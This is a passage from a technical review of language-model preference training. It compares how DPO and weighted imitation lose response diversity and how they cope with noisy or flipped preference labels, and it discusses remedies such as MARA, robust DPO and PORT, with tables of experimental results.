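On creative writing, Think's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stories used more varied wording but had more similar content. An AI judge still preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time.

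Some of the lost diversity comes from removing wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers only. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss on an instruction-following test, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. On HumanEval, Think was right more often on the first attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but Instruct was more likely to succeed within 16 attempts (98.2% against 95.7%).

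These experiments did not include SFT with graded weights, so the effect of exponential weights on the variety of responses to each prompt is still only a prediction from the loss.

### Remedies and their costs

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target with mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It picks a good response z that is common under the reference, and gives every response y above a quality threshold the reward

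r(x,z) + β·log(π_ref(z|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

All good responses then have the same probability under the RLHF target. In the toy example at β = 0.5 with a threshold of 2, C and D each get 39%, instead of 13% and 79%. But the average reward falls from 3.50 to 2.51, because the method treats C and D as equally good.

MARA, which modifies the online method RLOO, was tested on creative questions with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A separate reward model supplied the test rewards.

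| Method | Training reward | Test reward | EAD | Embedding distance | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA lowered the training reward only slightly and improved the test reward, but it did not restore the lost embedding distance. Reproducing MARA exactly in weighted imitation would be difficult. If π_ref generated the data, each good response would need a weight proportional to 1/π_ref(y|x), and a few rare responses would dominate training. Giving equal weights to all good responses in a prompt's list is more practical, though it ignores differences in quality above the threshold.

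*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the toy example without a KL penalty, B, C and D would get 14%, 29% and 57%. The average reward would be 3, compared with 4 for a policy that always answers D.

For DPO, the simplest remedies change the labels or the pairs. If raters can record a tie, the loss no longer has to make one of two equally good answers less likely. Diverse preference optimization (DivPO) favours varied responses when it forms preferences. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats a set of answers as one response and ranks varied sets above repetitive ones. Its preferred sets contain different wordings of the same answer, so training on them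 would not teach a model to offer different ideas.

Karouzos and colleagues recommend collecting SFT data from several differently trained models. They expect this to slow the loss of diversity but perhaps not to change the final level, since Think and Instruct finished at similar levels. The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, kept much more diversity but were much less accurate. They solved 50% to 61% of the problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

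## Noisy and wrong rankings

Rankings contain mistakes, and a loss that fits the rankings exactly also fits the mistakes. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates of how often preference labels disagree with a more reliable judgement. The rates were 19% to 37% for crowd workers, 15% to 41% for AI judges that follow written principles, and 21% to 37% for reward models.

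### Random flips, near-ties and shared biases

Labels can be wrong for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

A random flip is an accidental labeling error, such as a click on the wrong button, that is equally likely on every pair. Averaging more labels for the same pair reduces the effect of these errors.

Near-ties produce wrong labels even when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, 47.5% of labels will favour the worse one, though each such label does little harm because the responses are almost equally good. The 2026 paper *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* drew one Bradley-Terry label for each of 300,000 pairs, and 33.6% of the labels contradicted the true order.

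A bias that raters share is harder to correct than random noise. In the toy example, C has a reward of 2 and A has a reward of 0. If A is much longer and raters value the extra length at 3 points, 73% of them will choose A. Collecting more labels only makes the wrong order look more certain. Weighted imitation and DPO both learn this wrong order, and no loss that uses only the rankings can detect the error.

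### One pair with 20% of its labels flipped

Suppose that C is better than A, and that 20% of the labels are the wrong way round. At β = 1, the reward gap of 2 gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the label decides which response gets the larger weight, C's average target under weighted imitation is

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73.

Without flips, C's target would be 0.88. A flip rate of ε multiplies the target's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. Any rate below 50% therefore preserves the order, but at 40% C's target is only 0.58.

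With many labels for the pair, DPO learns a margin of log(0.8/0.2)/β, or 1.39/β, which also has the right sign. Under the reference policy, C's log-probability is 1.90 below A's, so C becomes more likely than A only if β is below 0.73. Without flips, the labels would all agree and the margin would be infinite, so in this case the flips protect DPO from over-optimization.

Most datasets have one label per pair, so a flexible model can fit each pair separately, including the fifth with flipped labels. On the flipped pairs, weighted imitation's target still gives C a probability of 12%, while DPO's optimum gives it zero.

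DPO's gradient makes this worse late in training, because its factor σ(−βm) is largest on pairs that the model ranks against the label. Suppose the model has learned to favour the better response in every pair, so that βm is 4 on correctly labelled pairs and −4 on flipped ones. A correctly labelled pair then has a gradient weight of 0.018, and a flipped pair has a weight of 0.98. If a fifth of the pairs are flipped, they supply 93% of the total gradient weight. Weighted imitation also pulls hardest on the pairs it fits worst, but it stops pulling on C when C's share reaches 12%.

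The next table shows the effect of one wrong label, A over C, on a model with a separate logit for each response. It gives the push on each logit at β = 1 and the probabilities after one step of size 1.

| Response | Reference | Push, weighted imitation | Push, DPO | After weighted imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.28 | +0.50 | 71% | 73% |
| B | 30% | −0.30 | 0 | 20% | 22% |
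| C | 9% | +0.03 | −0.50 | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| D | 1% | −0.01 | 0 | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Both losses raise the probability of the bad response A by about the same amount, but only DPO directly lowers C's. Under weighted imitation, C's probability falls slightly because A's rises so much, but an exact fit would eventually give C 12%, more than it had under the reference. C loses this protection if the dataset keeps only the winners, since it then has no weight. The drawback is that when the labels are correct, weighted imitation doesn't directly lower A's probability either.

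### Weights from ranks and weights from scores

If the weights depend only on rank, every flipped label swaps them. A reward model fitted to many similar pairs can avoid this. If its fitted probability that C wins is 80%, the reward gap is 1.39. At β = 1, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20 on every copy of the pair, including those with flipped labels, and the average target for C is 0.80 instead of 0.73.

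Scores also handle near-ties better. Rewards of 2 and 1.9 give weights of 0.52 and 0.48 at β = 1, so it hardly matters which response won. A rule that assigns weights of 0.88 and 0.12 by rank would weight the pair as if one response were clearly better.

A rank rule limits the damage from any one mistake. If the reward model overrates A by 5 points, exponential weighting gives A 95% of the weight, while the rank rule never gives it more than 88%. Exponential weights also magnify random scoring errors, as the analysis of over-optimization showed.

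A contrastive loss can use scores in the same way. In *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) multiplied each pair's loss by the reward gap raised to a power α between 0 and 1, so near-ties counted for less. They trained Alpaca-7B on helpful and harmless dialogue and scored it with a reward model not used in DPO's training. The average score was −1.068 before training, −1.010 after DPO and −0.961 after DPO with α = 0.5. Weighting by the gap nearly doubled DPO's small gain. However, the gap is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label, so those pairs need separate treatment.

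Disagreements of this kind led Du and colleagues to avoid the helpful and harmless training data. They blamed the scores, but the labels may also have been wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that conflicted with a reward model's judgments, 25% of those in the same dataset and 20% of those in a summarization dataset. DPO on the modified datasets beat the SFT model in 55.7% and 60.2% of comparisons, respectively, more often than DPO on the original labels did. The reversal evidently corrected more labels than it made wrong, though using a different reward model might have done the opposite.

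### Poor responses instead of wrong labels

Bad responses can also affect DPO when they are correctly labelled, because the model it starts from may have been trained on them. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) added low-quality movie reviews to the SFT data and left the preference pairs unchanged. DPO from the resulting model earned clearly lower rewards at the same KL divergence than DPO without the added reviews, but the difference vanished once the divergence reached about 10.

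Baheti and colleagues tested A-LoL, their filtered form of weighted imitation, on two sets of Reddit comments, one with 88,000 highly upvoted replies and the other with 87,000 downvoted replies. The reward was the sum of five scores between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, predicted chance of a good reception, and variety of vocabulary. For each dataset, they trained a 355-million-parameter DialoGPT model by SFT, then continued training it with different methods.

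A-LoL discarded every reply with a negative advantage, which removed about 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones. The table shows average test rewards.

| Method | Trained on upvoted replies | Trained on downvoted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.93 | 2.87 |
| Imitation weighted by reward | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| A-LoL with reward, not advantage | 2.95 | 2.91 |
| A-LoL without importance weights | 3.15 | 3.13 |
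| A-LoL | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| A-LoL, weights per token | 3.28 | 3.18 |
| A-LoL with a KL penalty | 3.18 | 3.18 |

Weighting by raw reward barely helped, probably because most replies had similar total rewards. Subtracting a baseline and dropping the replies below it produced most of the improvement. The importance weights added little in the basic version.

A-LoL trained on downvoted replies scored nearly as well as A-LoL trained on upvoted ones, which Baheti and colleagues consider evidence of robustness to bad data. But the scores of the two starting models differed by only 0.06, so by this measure the downvoted replies were not much worse. The evaluation also used the same five scores as the training. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can remove responses that the reward function scores low, but not that it helps when the reward function is wrong.

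### How quickly noise harms DPO

In early experiments, Gao and colleagues added controlled amounts of noise to DPO's labels. They trained T5 models with 770 million parameters on summarization and helpful dialogue, and took the correct labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model. They compared random flips with two other kinds of noise. One followed a Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable temperature, so near-ties flipped most often. The other added normally distributed errors to the reward scores.

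Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The factor 1 − 2ε, where ε is the noise rate, may explain why the win rate falls faster as noise increases. Going from 10% to 20% wrong labels removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40% to 45% removes half. At 45%, DPO still beat the SFT model more than half the time.

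At the same noise rate, all three kinds of noise did similar harm. Gao and colleagues raised the noise rate by raising the temperature, and at high temperatures raters also get many clear pairs wrong. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that mislabeling near-ties does little harm.

Filtering helped with two of the three kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs with a large reward gap. Requiring a Bradley-Terry confidence of at least 80% removed over half the pairs but improved the results for near-ties and score errors. It did not help with random flips, which affect clear pairs as often as close ones. The filter used the correct reward model, so a weaker model should bring a smaller gain. Increasing β or dropout generally did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

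*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that DPO got steadily worse as more labels were flipped. It compared DPO trained on flipped labels with DPO trained on the original ones, using 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and a reward model as judge. DPO scored 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean the flips did no harm.

### Label smoothing, robust DPO and IPO

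If developers know the flip rate ε, they can build it into the loss. Write L(y_w, y_l) for DPO's loss on the recorded order and L(y_l, y_w) for its loss on the reverse order. Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO (cDPO), combines the two:

L_smooth = (1 − ε)·L(y_w, y_l) + ε·L(y_l, y_w).

Even with a single label, this loss is lowest at a finite margin, log((1 − ε)/ε)/β. But if the labels already contain flips, smoothing counts the noise twice. In the pair where 80% of labels favour C, smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers C's effective share to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the margin falls from 1.39/β to 0.75/β.

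Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reverse loss instead of adding it:

L_robust = [(1 − ε)·L(y_w, y_l) − ε·L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaging over the random flips gives the loss for the correct order a coefficient of [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1, and the two terms for the wrong order cancel. The average is therefore the DPO loss on clean labels.

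The correction assumes that every label flips independently with the same probability ε, which is below one half. Near-ties and shared biases don't fit these assumptions. Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that ε is known, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation. Their guarantee on the trained policy's reward applies to models whose logits are linear in fixed features, and requires a reference policy that covers all those features. Under these conditions, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO on clean labels, which is 2.8 times as much when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times as much when 40% are.

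Chowdhury and colleagues also give the exact negative log-likelihood of a label that may have been flipped with probability ε, −log[(1 − ε)·σ(βm) + ε·σ(−βm)]. They reject this loss because its average over noisy labels differs from DPO's loss on clean labels, but with enough labels its optimum still gives the correct preference probability.

IPO does not take a flip rate as input. With many labels, 20% of them wrong, the optimal βm under its squared loss falls from 1 to 0.6, again a factor of 1 − 2ε. All margins shrink by the same proportion, so the order stays the same.

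The losses differ greatly on individual pairs. The next table shows how strongly each one pushes to widen the margin at ε = 0.2. A negative number means the loss pushes to narrow it.

| Loss | Model contradicts the label (βm = −4) | Model undecided (βm = 0) | Model agrees with the label (βm = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Robust DPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
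| Exact noisy likelihood | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| IPO | 10 | 2 | −6 |

Robust DPO pushes harder than DPO on every pair, including in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the correct labels to outweigh the flipped ones. With one label per pair and a flexible model, the correct labels need not outweigh them. The push never falls below one third, so the loss has no lower bound, which is the danger that Du and colleagues see in negative weights. The theory avoids this by limiting the size of the parameters. Under the exact likelihood, labels that the model confidently contradicts have almost no effect, which helps if the model is right but makes a confident mistake hard to correct.

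Weighted imitation can use the same correction. To restore C's average target of 0.88, the labelled winner needs a weight of (0.88 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.13 and the labelled loser needs a weight of (0.12 − 0.2)/0.6 = −0.13. An unbiased correction can require the negative weights that weighted imitation is meant to avoid. Correcting the reward model's training loss instead prevents this, because the exponential weights are positive for any score.

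Chowdhury and colleagues found some evidence for that approach when they trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. Training the reward model with the robust loss raised PPO's average reward from 0.78 to 0.94, close to the 0.99 it reached with clean labels. Among the methods that train directly on pairs, the rewards after 1,000 steps were 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.90 for SLiC, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.82 for IPO. The task suited the theory, since the flips were random and the dataset excluded near-ties.

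### Correcting individual pairs

In real data, some labels are more likely to be wrong than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore proposes a loss for label flips whose probability depends on the pair, and several 2026 methods estimate each label's reliability during training.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) estimates whether each pair is correctly labelled, flipped or tied by comparing the model's current margin on the pair with the recent average. A margin well above average counts as evidence that the label is correct, one well below average that it is flipped, and one near average that the pair is tied. The loss mixes ordinary DPO, reversed DPO and a term that keeps the margin small, in proportions that depend on this evidence. Training starts with plain DPO because early margins are weak evidence.

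Over 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average, and the next-best method won 55.5%. Label smoothing lost to plain DPO in 18 of 21 cases on UltraFeedback, which covered three models with seven benchmarks each. A correction designed for uniform label flips can therefore make results worse on ordinary data.

PLC-DPO risks letting the model confirm its own errors. Cho and colleagues report that the sorting was stable in their diagnostics. But *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* found that when labels were flipped at random, PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over correct and flipped pairs. Its gains in that test probably came from weaker training on all pairs, not from finding the wrong labels. RW-DPO, the method that paper proposes, concentrated its corrections on the flipped pairs and performed about as well as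 PLC-DPO. At every flip rate, RW-DPO trained on the flipped labels beat DPO trained on the original labels, so it must improve on DPO in some way besides undoing the added flips.

Finding wrong labels gets harder as they become more common. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a small network to weight pairs by their reliability. This method outperformed the others in the paper's summarization tests, but when 40% of the labels were flipped, correct and flipped pairs overlapped more in the features the network uses to tell them apart.

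### PORT: weights for individual tokens

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *PORT* that even a weight for each pair is too coarse, because a rejected answer can contain correct steps and a preferred one can contain errors. They derive an upper bound on how far noise distorts the gradient. The token weights that minimize this bound decrease exponentially with the chance of a flip and with the size of the token's gradient.

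Neither quantity is cheap to find, so PORT substitutes a simpler one. It ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a batch as percentiles. If F_w and F_l are the percentiles of the tokens at the same position in the preferred and rejected responses, the weight at that position is

1.5·exp(−0.3·(F_l − F_w)).

A position counts for less if the model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the preferred one. This probability gap is a rough substitute for the size of the gradient. The two had a correlation of 0.45 over 8,752 tokens, and tokens at the same position in two different answers may be unrelated.

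With 30% of AlpacaFarm labels flipped, PORT did best on three of the four measures. A separate model of human preferences computed the rewards, and GPT judged the win rates.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B, reward | LLaMA2-7B, win rate | Qwen3-4B, reward | Qwen3-4B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.66 | 56.8% | 2.18 | 46.3% |
| IPO | 2.75 | 57.4% | 2.15 | 46.7% |
| Label smoothing | 3.18 | 60.5% | 2.38 | 46.9% |
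| Robust DPO | 3.30 | 62.1% | 2.60 | 50.4% |
| SamS (filters the data) | 3.68 | 64.8% | 2.84 | 53.8% |
| PORT | 3.82 | 67.6% | 2.98 | 53.6% |

Its lead over SamS in reward is no larger than the variation between random seeds. Label smoothing beat DPO here but not in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, so its value seems to depend on the task.

In a test on harmless dialogue, PORT's advantage over DPO grew with the noise. As the rate of flipped rankings rose from 20% to 40%, the share of safe answers fell from 45% to 38% for DPO and from 56% to 53% for PORT. When the noise at the 40% level came mainly from near-ties, PORT's share was 49%.

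The token weights themselves may not be the cause. In the formula, the percentiles differ by at most 1, so the weights range only from 1.1 to 2.0. Multiplying every token's log-ratio by 1.5 has the same effect as raising β by half, so a fair test of the token weights needs a DPO baseline with that larger β.

### The same noise in both families

No published study appears to compare weighted imitation with DPO on the same deliberately corrupted rankings. The baselines in *PORT* include SFT and many DPO variants, but not RWR or AWR. Wang flipped 5% to 20% of labels in small synthetic problems, but compared only contrastive losses, both pairwise and listwise. In reinforcement learning, *CAWR* (2025) proposes a corruption-averse form of AWR.

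The prediction that weighted imitation does less damage than DPO to mislabeled good responses is based on the form of the loss. To test it, researchers would have to train the reward model on the flipped labels too. Otherwise weighted imitation would get clean scores while DPO got noisy labels, and the comparison would measure the quality of the reward model.
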